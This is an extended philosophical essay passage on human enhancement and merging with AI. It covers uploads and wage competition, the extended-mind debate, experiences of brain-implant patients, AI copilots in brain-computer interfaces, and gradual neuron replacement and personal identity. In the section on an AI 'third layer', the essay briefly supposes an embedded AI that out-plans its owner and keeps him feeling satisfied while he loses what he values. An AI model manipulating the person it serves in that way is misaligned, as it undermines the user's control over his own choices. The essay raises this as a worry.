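Suppose firms pay $100,000 a year for an emulated contract lawyer, who costs $10,000 a year to run. Most emulated lawyers will copy themselves only if each copy would have at least $50,000 a year to live on, but one woman finds life worth living on $15,000. She borrows to buy more hardware and keeps copying herself, since each copy can earn enough to repay the loan. Wages fall towards $15,000. The other lawyers must accept the lower wage or leave the trade, and before long most contract lawyers are copies of her.

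Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once about 1,000 people who compete for jobs have been scanned, and about as many useful adjustments to their minds have been found, wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware. Most of the pay would go to the copies of about 1,000 originals. He expects these copies to work perhaps 12 hours a day. He also expects them to be sociable, often married and mostly pleased to exist, but Econlib (2016) disputes this. It argues that employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group would surely choose the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If so, we could learn little about the copies from analogies with ordinary humans, on which much of Hanson's picture depends.

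Nobody can copy a person with an implant, so selection would be much slower among hybrids than among software minds. Suppose one type of mind grows 5 per cent faster than the rest in each round. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, it would take about 94 rounds to reach half. That is more than 2,500 years if a round is a human generation, but less than two years if a round is a week, as it could be for software.

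But habits can spread without anyone having children, because people copy what works. This is the basis of Bostrom's bleaker argument, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), about people who hand over their skills to modules that may not be conscious. A negotiator might begin with a module that reads faces, then add one that drafts replies, then one that decides which concessions to make. Specialists would have tuned each module for its task, so it would do the work better than her own mind had, and colleagues who refused it would lose business. She would have no competitive reason to stop at any step. Bostrom feared that this could produce an extraordinarily intelligent and complex civilisation containing nobody whose welfare mattered. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of his later book, adds that minds which outsource most of their thinking would become less distinct as individuals.

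The argument depends on consciousness being unnecessary for competitive work, and nobody knows whether it is. If good planning requires combining information from across the mind, and doing so makes a mind conscious, then competition would preserve consciousness. People also do many things unconsciously, such as driving a familiar road, without ceasing to be conscious beings. A defender of Bostrom's argument can grant both points and still be alarmed. The market would reward the negotiator's results, and a rival or client could not observe whether anyone was experiencing the negotiation. If consciousness made a mind even slightly less efficient, competition would do nothing to preserve it.

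### Agreeing to hold back

The usual reply is that people can see this coming and agree on limits. Anna and Ben both prefer 0 to −3, so they would sign an agreement not to get implants. But each could then gain 2 units by secretly getting one. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed 2 units. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed 8 units, nearly three times the cost of the implant.

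Professional sport is the nearest existing example of a ban on enhancement. Athletes have submitted to drug tests for decades because most would rather compete without taking dangerous drugs, though some have cheated throughout. A ban on implants might be easier to enforce than a ban on drugs, because implants show up on scans. A ban on handing over too much of one's thinking to software would be much harder to enforce, because nobody could say exactly where the limit is.

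National rules can also fail because other countries don't adopt them. Bostrom thought that lasting control over this kind of evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. It could ban the most harmful changes or, more gently, tax minds that had given up what makes life worth living and subsidise those that hadn't, so that giving it up no longer brought a competitive advantage.

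Hanson is sceptical of bans. He argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even a world government might miss people who copied themselves in secret. Delay could make matters worse, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime and the first uploads could fill almost every job before latecomers arrived. In his later book, he says that regulating copies would take strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. He would rather tax uploads and pay the proceeds to people who lose their wages. He concedes that, counted per copy, this taxes the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

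A tax would need nearly as much coordination as a ban, since uploads could move to wherever it was lowest. Either would require surveillance close to what Rafferty feared from a dictatorship with access to people's brains. Milder measures may still be worth having. Dozens of countries forbid pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and although a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, no open market has followed. That is encouraging, but there was little pressure from employers to edit embryos, whereas rules on implants would have to restrain people who could lose their jobs by obeying them.

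### What the law covers

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records electrical activity through the scalp. Under the free licence, the company stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying. It also kept data for research after users closed their accounts. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The judges held that agreeing to general terms did not amount to express consent to research, and they told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

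That distinction matters because few people know what they have agreed to. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90 per cent of internet users accepted terms of service without reading them.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing it. California lets people limit how a company uses it, but excludes information that the company infers from other sources. California's definition would therefore cover a user's mood measured with a headset, but not one inferred from her typing. Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026.

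UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity, and advises against non-medical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It comes closer than the American laws to addressing the pressure people may face to use the technology, but it doesn't bind any government.

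Laws on enhancing healthy people mostly concern safety. The European Union regulates brain stimulators that send currents or magnetic fields through the skull much as it regulates medical devices, even if the seller claims no medical benefit. American surgeons can generally use an approved device for purposes the regulator has not approved, so an implant approved for people with paralysis could reach some healthy customers without the regulator ever deciding that enhancement is acceptable. None of these rules addresses the lawyers' problem, which is that Anna could give informed, express consent to a safe device with excellent privacy protection and still wish that neither she nor Ben had needed it.

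### What people say they want

Most Americans say they don't want an implant for enhancement. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately, and 78 per cent said they would not want one. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Yet 77 per cent favoured using such chips to help paralysed people move, so respondents objected more to the purpose than to the device.

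When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, about a third of respondents said they would want an implant, compared with a fifth in 2021. The wording differed, so the fall may not reflect a change in opinion. Both surveys came before Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, and before most people had used a chatbot.

Respondents seem to have understood the game quite well, since most expected that people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common, and that the gap between rich and poor would grow. About half said the idea would be more acceptable without surgery, and Merge Labs is trying to build a device that doesn't require it. Such a device would lower the cost in the lawyers' table without changing the advantage over a rival, so more people would buy one, including some of the 78 per cent.

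## When an artificial component is part of a person

Suppose a mathematician buys an implant because she wants to share in what AI achieves. If an AI system proves a theorem and explains it to her, the system has made the discovery and she has learned about it. But supporters of merging think that if the system is part of her mind, its proofs are hers, just as an idea that her cortex produces is hers. Whether they are right depends on what makes a component part of someone's mind rather than merely useful to it.

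### Otto's notebook

The best-known answer comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and they often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The only relevant difference they could find between the implant and the button was that the implant is inside her skull, and relying on that difference would assume what is in dispute.

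"The Extended Mind," a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers's main example applies the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides hers. On their view, a man with an identical brain whose notebook listed 51st Street would have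 a different belief.

They named four features that make Otto's case convincing.

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They were unsure about the last feature, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Access also doesn't have to be perfect. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep or has drunk too much.

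A component can belong to a mind without a high-bandwidth connection. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain. She takes longer to recall an address, but she still believes it. On their account, people may already have extended their minds without surgery.

### Being connected and being part

The American philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers confuse affecting someone's thinking with being part of it. They made the point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. A thing can be indispensable to someone's thinking without being part of it, just as the heart supplies the kidneys with blood but doesn't filter it.

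They also proposed a positive test. Thoughts are about things without anyone agreeing on what they mean, whereas "53rd Street" on paper means something only because people share a way of writing. Human memory also has characteristic patterns, such as retaining the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. Otto's notebook shows none of these patterns, so a science of memory could explain little about it.

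Clark replied that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic. A single neuron doesn't either, yet neurons are part of a system that does. Something is part of a system because of the work it does there, and being connected is just how it comes to do that work. As for meaning, someone who pictures a street map in her head is using symbols whose meaning people agreed on, and she is certainly thinking.

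The reply succeeds against the joke, but the objection still rules out the common argument that an AI system is part of someone because it is wired to her. An advocate of merging has to say what the system does in that person's thinking, and there is no agreed list of what would be enough. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, describes a growing preference for treating being part of a person as a matter of degree. On this approach, a device is more or less integrated with its user depending on how reliable it is, how much she trusts it, how closely it is tailored to her, how fast information flows between them and how hard it would be to replace.

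Even a generous view of what counts as part of a person may not give the mathematician what he or she wants. Clark and Chalmers thought that other people could extend a mind. A man's accountant might hold some of his beliefs about his finances, if he trusted and relied on her enough. But if she invents a new way to value a business, he hasn't invented it. Otto's notebook stores what Otto already accepted, so the question of who discovered it doesn't arise. An AI system that proves new theorems is much more like the accountant.

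### When the notebook produces new text

Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature, and that people should judge the threats and promises of AI with this in mind. Downes (2025) quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information is part of a person's extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows. He expects people to get used to this as they use more personalised AI. But he doesn't regard the change as automatically good, and told New Scientist that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail, for instance in a power cut.

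Today's chatbots have some of the four features more clearly than others. A programmer who talks to one all day consults it constantly and without difficulty. But she hasn't previously accepted most of what it tells her, and whether she accepts it automatically depends on how careful she is. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. By this standard, awkwardly, a chatbot becomes part of a user's mind if she believes whatever it produces, but not if she checks every answer. Otto, by contrast, had good reason for the trust that made his notebook part of him, because he had written it himself.

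Authorship is harder to assign when a machine supplies material between a person's intention and the finished work. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces the term in its title for such cases, using drawing and writing as examples, and warns of creative atrophy, alienation and a loss of authenticity. A writer who lets software finish her sentence may have trouble telling afterwards whether the ending expressed what she already meant or changed what she meant.

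### A third layer that feels like "I"

Musk pictures AI as a third layer of the mind, above the limbic system and the cortex, and this idea relies heavily on how the layer would feel to its owner. In the 2017 article that niplav quotes, Musk says, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Tim Urban, who wrote the article, says that even if the layer disagreed with its owner about strategy at work, she would feel in two minds, not as if she were arguing with someone. Urban admits that he struggled with this idea at first because he kept imagining a voice in his head.

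Such a layer would satisfy most of Clark and Chalmers's conditions better than any notebook. It would always be there, its answers would arrive at once, and its owner would accept them automatically because they would seem to be her own. She would not have accepted a new idea from it beforehand, but that can't disqualify the layer, since the same is true of new ideas that occur to her without it. The more important difference is that the layer's ideas would depend on how a company had trained it, as well as on the memories, habits and wishes that her other ideas grow out of.

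niplav's objection to the comparison was that the limbic system is not a cleverer agent than the cortex with different goals. Parts of a brain do sometimes pull against each other, as when a man who has decided to stop drinking wants a drink by evening. But he can get the better of the craving by pouring away the bottles in the morning, because a craving doesn't make plans. If an AI layer had an aim that he didn't share, it would be the better planner, and it could arrange matters so that the morning never seemed the right time.

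Musk could use the same comparison to support his case. In a brain, the cleverer layer already serves the simpler one, so perhaps an AI layer would serve the cortex in the same way. This is the best version of the idea, but the cortex has a mixed record of serving the simpler layer. People have used their intelligence to invent contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, which provide the pleasures of sex and sugar without the children or calories that made those appetites useful to their ancestors. An AI layer might similarly keep its owner feeling that she was getting what she wanted while she lost the things she cared about.

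### What people with implants say

Nobody has an AI layer, but some people have lived for years with simpler devices. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held device showed how likely a seizure was. The implant never stimulated the brain. The patient decided how to respond to a warning, such as by taking medication or going somewhere safe.

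One woman, Patient 6, said the device "was like an alien at first". Later she kept it near her at night like a teddy bear, and unlike Otto, she took it along when she showered. "It was me, it became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself". Patient 3 had the same kind of device and hated it. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and a gadget that was "always beeping and always red" made her feel that she was always ill and had no control. She became depressed again. Patient 4 mostly ignored the signals. The other three felt more confident but didn't describe the device as part of themselves.

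Six interviews are too few to establish how common these reactions are, and Gilbert and colleagues note that a patient's feelings don't indicate how accurate her account is. They say even Patient 6's sense that "nothing could stop me" may have distorted her view of what she could do. Still, the contrast between patients is informative because they all had the same technology. Cassinadri uses Patient 3 as a counterexample to the view that closeness to the brain and constant interaction are enough to make a device part of a person's self.

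Patient 6 was Rita Leggett, whom later papers call Patient R. Doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she had barely left her house before the trial. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a warning from the implant once gave her time to leave the hairdresser and get safely into bed at home. Then NeuroVista, the implant company, ran out of money, and she had to have the device removed although she wanted to keep it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying that she lost a part of herself "that could never be replaced". Gilbert, Ienca and Cook published her case in 2023.

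They also report an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that Leggett's device met the conditions for extending her mind, since it was permanently connected, she trusted and depended on it, and its information was integrated with her thinking. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the device only gave her information, as a smoke alarm does, and that she did the thinking. Both descriptions fit the facts, and on either one, she could no longer plan an afternoon with the same confidence after the implant was removed.

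Such a loss may give a patient a claim to her implant regardless of what philosophers decide about her mind. *The ethics of explantation* proposes that someone whose implant largely fills the function of a body part has essentially the same type of right to it as to the body part, even if she received it in a trial. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that trial sponsors have a duty to keep such devices working. Current practice tends to favor removal. Zhao and Lin point out that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI but has no equivalent arrangement for people who want to keep theirs. They recommend that leaving a study no longer imply removal of the implant, and that doctors ask patients again about removal after they have lived with the device.

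Devices that stimulate the brain raise a different problem because they can change the patient, sometimes in ways that the family notices and the patient does not. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and a unit in the chest sends pulses through them, usually to control the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. A significant number of patients have psychiatric changes afterwards, so Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's who had had the operation for *I Miss Being Me*. The earlier epilepsy paper describes some recipients of deep brain stimulation as unable to recognise themselves in the person they used to be. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a literature review on removing implants, mentions patients who felt powerless or as if they were becoming a "machine", and others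 who felt liberated.

These experiences suggest that a feeling of "I" doesn't prove a merge has succeeded. Because stimulation acts inside the brain, the changes it makes to someone's moods and interests may feel like her own even when her husband no longer recognises her. It can also leave her feeling like a stranger to herself even though her hands work better than they have in years. Depending on a device doesn't prove that a merge has succeeded either. The Davis speech-implant user writes in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that he "cannot fathom" life without his implant, but he also calls it a product that simply works and lists three improvements he would like.

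### Sharing control with software

People who control machines with their brains also tend to take responsibility for them. Zhao and Lin cite interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users. By about the second day of training, one had switched from saying "I move the robotic arm" to saying "I moved my arm". Another was annoyed with himself when the system issued a wrong command, because he assumed he hadn't concentrated. He may have been right, but the decoder could also have misread a good signal. Experiments suggest that using a BCI can give people an illusion of control, so someone may claim an action that the software mostly produced.

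That risk grows when an AI "copilot" helps to steer. Lee and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one in 2025 with a cap of scalp electrodes, which needs no surgery. As a paralysed man tried to move a cursor to a target, the copilot estimated where he wanted it to go and helped to move it there. He hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed without it. With a second copilot, which used a camera, he could also direct a robotic arm to pick up blocks and move them to new places, a task he could not complete without the copilot.

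The blocks went where he wanted, so it seems fair to say that he moved them, much as a driver with power steering turns the car. That would seem less fair to say if the copilot had chosen where they went. Engineers must decide how much to leave to the machine in every such system. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a range from systems that pass sensor information to the user to machines that do much of the navigation themselves, with the user giving up more autonomy at each step. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control by the brain, but users have preferred to keep more control.

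With language, the software can supply the content as well as the steering. Bradford Smith, an American with ALS who cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. In 2025 he told MIT Technology Review about an app that follows his conversations and uses Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to suggest replies. Smith picks one with his implant, and the app reads it out in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, the chatbot suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith chose that reply and was delighted with it.

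In late October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours building new features with a participant in the company's speech trial. El Español reports that one feature lets the user start a Grok agent and give it a task without using hands or voice. The feature is a prototype, and Neuralink has published no evidence of how well it works. An agent can carry out many steps after a single instruction, so its user would approve far less of the result than Smith does when he picks a sentence.

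### Whose joke was it?

Four questions help sort these cases. Who set the aim? Who could override the component, and what would they give up by doing so? Who is responsible for the result? What would the person lose if someone took the component away? The answers don't always support the same conclusion. Leggett lost a great deal when surgeons removed her implant, but it had never chosen anything for her. Smith's reply about the carrots is a better test of all four questions, because he and the software both contributed to it.

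Smith set the general aim, which was to stay in the conversation and say something useful to a friend who had asked for help. The software set the range of things he could easily say. If it offered him four replies, his choice carried at most two bits of information, while a 12-word reply carries about 72 at the usual estimate of one bit per character, so Grok supplied nearly all the detail. His choice can still matter a great deal if only one of the four replies is what he would have wanted to say, but it matters much less if all four are cheerful and he is in a bad mood.

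He could ignore the app's suggestions and type his own answer with the cursor. At, say, eight words a minute, a 12-word answer would take a minute and a half, and by then his friends might be talking about something else. So he has a real veto, but the delay pushes him towards the menu. To find out how much the veto matters, one could check how often he uses it. His friend could learn something about him from his acceptance of the carrots if he rejected a third of the menus, but almost nothing if he always took the top suggestion.

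Smith is responsible for the reply. He read it before he sent it, his friend would thank him for it, and if it had been cruel he would have had to apologise. Holding him responsible is fair only if he has time to read the options properly. Neuralink or the makers of Grok would share the blame if the app spoke a reply he hadn't picked, or favoured a florist who had paid for the recommendation. The friend also needs to know whether Smith or a chatbot composed the words, which matters more to a friend than how the voice was made. In October Neuralink tested an optional greeting that tells people on the phone that the caller is using an assistive communication device, but it doesn't tell them who composed the words.

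If Neuralink withdrew the chatbot's suggestions, Smith would be slower and perhaps less funny in company, but he could still type whatever he wanted. Removing the implant would take away his present way of using a computer. The implant is therefore a much better candidate for being part of him than the chatbot, even though he uses both at once and the chatbot does most of the composing.

So he did make the reply, though he didn't invent the joke. The same is true when people repeat a good line they heard from someone else, and nobody minds much when it only concerns a present for a girlfriend. It would matter more in a wedding speech, where the guests want to know what the speaker thinks of the couple.

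Crediting the mathematician with the theorem would require stronger answers than the carrots did. If she posed the problem, rejected two dull proofs before accepting a third, and could defend that one against a hostile expert, she would have a fair claim to a share of the credit, as the head of a laboratory might. Moving the AI system from her desk into her skull would make it harder to take away and might let her reject a bad proof sooner, but it would not mean that she had thought of the proof she accepted.

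## Gradual replacement and the survival of the person

The mathematician with an AI system in her skull still has her own brain, so nobody doubts that she is there to share in its discoveries. She might later replace her brain too, a little at a time, as Chalmers expects people would have to do to match machines in the long run. If she dies during the process, she won't have kept pace with AI, though whatever replaces her may have. People who only want a capable successor could build one without surgery.

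She survives only if the resulting mind is conscious and is also her. It could be conscious without being her. Chalmers points out that a twin identical to him in every molecule would have the same kinds of experience as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers, he wouldn't survive just because his twin did.

### One neuron at a time

Philosophers usually approach the question of consciousness with a finer version of Moravec's surgery, in which the surgeon replaces neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Sensors on each chip detect the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, and the chip calculates how the neuron would have responded and sends out the same signals. Neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly, so chemical signals are needed only where chips meet biological tissue. Eventually the surgeon has replaced every neuron. The patient still behaves exactly as she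 would have without the surgery, because each chip responds as the original neuron did.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the simplest argument that she is still conscious: replacing one neuron makes no real difference to her consciousness, and neither does replacing the next, so neither does replacing them all. This kind of argument is unreliable, because the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

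### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued more carefully that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the set of states each part can be in and the way those states causally depend on inputs and on the earlier states of the other parts. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

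1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person's brain had no experience at all.
2. A series of brains then leads from the person to the copy. Each differs from the last by one neuron, and all of them behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops at a single neuron or fades gradually.
4. A sudden stop is very implausible. A surgeon could turn a patient's whole visual field on and off by swapping one neuron, and no known basic law of nature has a jump like that.
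5. If experience fades, some patient in the middle sees a tepid pink while sincerely judging that she sees bright red. She is rational and attentive, and wrong about nearly everything she experiences.
6. That is also very implausible, so the silicon copy probably has full experience.

Unlike the argument about the heap, this one allows for cases in between. Chalmers rejects them because the people in them would misdescribe their own experiences. He imagines such a person, Joe, at a noisy basketball game, complaining of a throbbing headache when he feels only a slight twinge.

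Joe's case does not rule out that the copy has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Chalmers's second argument is about this possibility.

1. Suppose that a person looks at an apple and sees red, while her silicon copy sees blue.
2. Divide the series between them into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so at least one stage makes a noticeable difference.
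3. Take a person at the start of that stage. A surgeon installs the silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between the two.
4. Each time the surgeon flips the switch, the apple's colour changes in her experience. It dances back and forth.
5. The circuit does exactly what the neurons did, so nothing else in her brain changes. She says nothing and forms no new judgement.
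6. It is extremely implausible that someone staring at an apple would fail to notice this, so the copy probably sees red too.

Chalmers offers these as arguments about plausibility, and admits that the second can't rule out a very slight difference in shade. He saw no point in performing the experiment, because the patient would certainly report that nothing had changed. This is a problem for the "chip test" proposed by the American philosopher Susan Schneider, in which doctors fit chips in people's brains and ask whether they have lost any experience. A patient's report of a loss would be strong evidence. But if the chip copies the neurons perfectly, she will report no loss whether or not there is one.

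In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers applied the first argument to gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replace neurons and may send their processing by radio to a computer outside the head. He predicted that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously believe that these friends and relatives lack consciousness. He is probably right about what people will believe, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they were conscious, so their behaviour is weak evidence.

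The first argument is weakest where it relies on the judgement of a patient whose brain is half silicon. A sceptic who gives no weight to a fully silicon brain's claim to be conscious has little reason to trust that patient. Chalmers can say that people are normally right about their own experience, but this has never been tested in someone with half their neurons replaced by chips.

### Three reasons to think the material matters

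The philosopher John Searle denied that the halfway patient would be mistaken. Chalmers quotes a passage in which Searle imagines a patient whose doctors hold up a red object. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." On Searle's account, her beliefs are correct but she has lost control of her speech. Chalmers replies that her brain has no place for the horrified belief. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would do if she were enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't suppose that the chips are horrified. The reply seems decisive unless beliefs can be independent of anything the brain does.

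Supporters of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory can accept that the patient is mistaken. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its Φ (phi) is high. Φ is roughly how much more the parts of a physical system determine its past and future states together than they do separately, and it depends on the physical wiring, whatever program is running. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect that a computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would count as many tiny systems with almost no Φ, because each transistor connects to few others. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) studied a small example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*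 (2025), the computer in that example had a fundamentally different structure of causes and effects from the system it simulated.

However, the theory doesn't require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious as people are. Someone who accepts the theory might therefore welcome chips wired like neurons but refuse to have an ordinary computer do the same work over a radio link.

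In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) tests Tononi's integrated information theory with a thought experiment. Tiny robots secretly transfer Tononi's brain activity to a computer, and the resulting "Twin Tononi" continues to argue that simulated brains feel nothing. When a scan of his head reveals the change, Shanahan expects that he would give up the theory before he gave up his belief that he was conscious. The original Tononi can hardly claim better evidence for his own consciousness, because Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, plays no part in causing what either of them says about being conscious.

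Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to switch to the simulation, undergo torture, have the memory wiped and switch back. If the theory is right, Tononi would not feel the torture, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept the offer. Refusal would prove little, since a person who was 95 per cent sure of the theory might still not risk a 5 per cent chance of torture for that sum. The objection about evidence is stronger, because Tononi and Koch treat each person's certainty of being conscious as the starting point of their theory, yet the theory implies that a mind with no consciousness would express the same certainty for the same kinds of reasons.

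The British neuroscientist Anil Seth questions the premise that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical messengers, spreads through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an impossible number of places. Some neuronal firing also seems to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so signalling is partly a way of staying alive. If the replacement parts behave differently from neurons, the patient's behaviour will change too, and there is no need to explain how her experience could fade while her behaviour stayed the same.

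Even some silicon is hard to copy in this way. Seth describes chip designs that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution. Some worked only because of where their components were relative to the power supply, and others worked only at the right room temperature, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection, writing that his principle doesn't apply to silicon brains if silicon can't duplicate a neuron's function. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can support a conscious system. So Seth could be right about chips without refuting Chalmers, but then the principle would not assure someone who wanted the operation that she would stay conscious. Her best hope is that a rough copy is good enough. People remain conscious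 even though their neurons are noisy and some of them die, so a chip might only need to stay within the range of a neuron's ordinary variation.

Seth also argues that conscious experience grows out of the constant work by which living bodies and their cells keep themselves going. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* observes that Seth is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Artificial neurons that repaired and maintained themselves might therefore satisfy him. On the present evidence, consciousness has a much better chance of surviving in parts that work physically like neurons than in software on a server.

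### Theories of survival

Even if the silicon brain is conscious, it might belong to somebody new. According to psychological theories of identity, a person survives as long as someone later is continuous with her in memory, intention and character. Of the two main kinds of biological theory, one requires enough of the same brain to keep working. The other, animalism, holds that a person is a human animal and survives exactly as long as that animal lives, even if it remembers nothing.

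Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory of personal identity and 17 per cent towards a biological one. When asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy of her elsewhere from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. In a 2020 survey, about 27 per cent of philosophers answered that a person would survive uploading, and 54 per cent that it would be death.

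Chalmers's own case for survival involves a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain every month for 100 months. It seems absurd that losing 1 per cent could turn Dave into someone else, and if each month leaves him the same man, he is the same man at the end. A critic who thinks a particular month kills him can divide that month's work into smaller steps, and will eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron kills a person. Another objection is that Dave survives to a lesser degree each month, which would make the treatment a slow death. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, and nobody thinks that is slowly killing us.

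Supporters of a biological theory have a good answer to that comparison. A living cell takes in new molecules and builds them into itself, so the same organism persists. A surgeon who replaces the cell with a chip has destroyed part of the organism, however well the chip performs.

If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours or minutes. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues that anyone who accepts slow replacement but rejects instant replacement must believe in a critical speed at which going even slightly faster would kill the person, even though the finished brain would be identical. Chalmers takes this argument seriously but still considers gradual uploading the safest kind, because Dave could remain conscious throughout.

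The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described three spectrums.

- In the psychological spectrum, surgeons alter more and more of a man's memories and character until his mind is like Napoleon's. His brain and body stay in place.
- In the physical spectrum, they replace more and more of his cells with exact duplicates, and his mind stays the same.
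- In the combined spectrum, they change both. At the near end they alter almost nothing. At the far end they destroy him and build, from new matter, a replica of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30.

The combined spectrum is the hardest argument to answer. The person at the near end is clearly Parfit, and the person at the far end clearly isn't. If there is always a right answer about whether he survives in the cases in between, then a few cells must make the difference between his living and dying, and no evidence could ever show which ones. Parfit thought it more reasonable to say that in the middle cases, once we know how much of his brain and mind is left, there is no further fact to discover.

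Parfit also argued that people should care about psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, rather than identity. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him. Yet if only one transplant had worked, he would have counted that as survival, and two successes can hardly be as bad as death. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of links is at least half the number that normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

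### Schneider's warning

Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI may amount to ending one's own life. She mainly criticizes patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain, regardless of what matter carries it. The view is natural for anyone who hopes to move from neurons to silicon, and Kurzweil holds a version of it.

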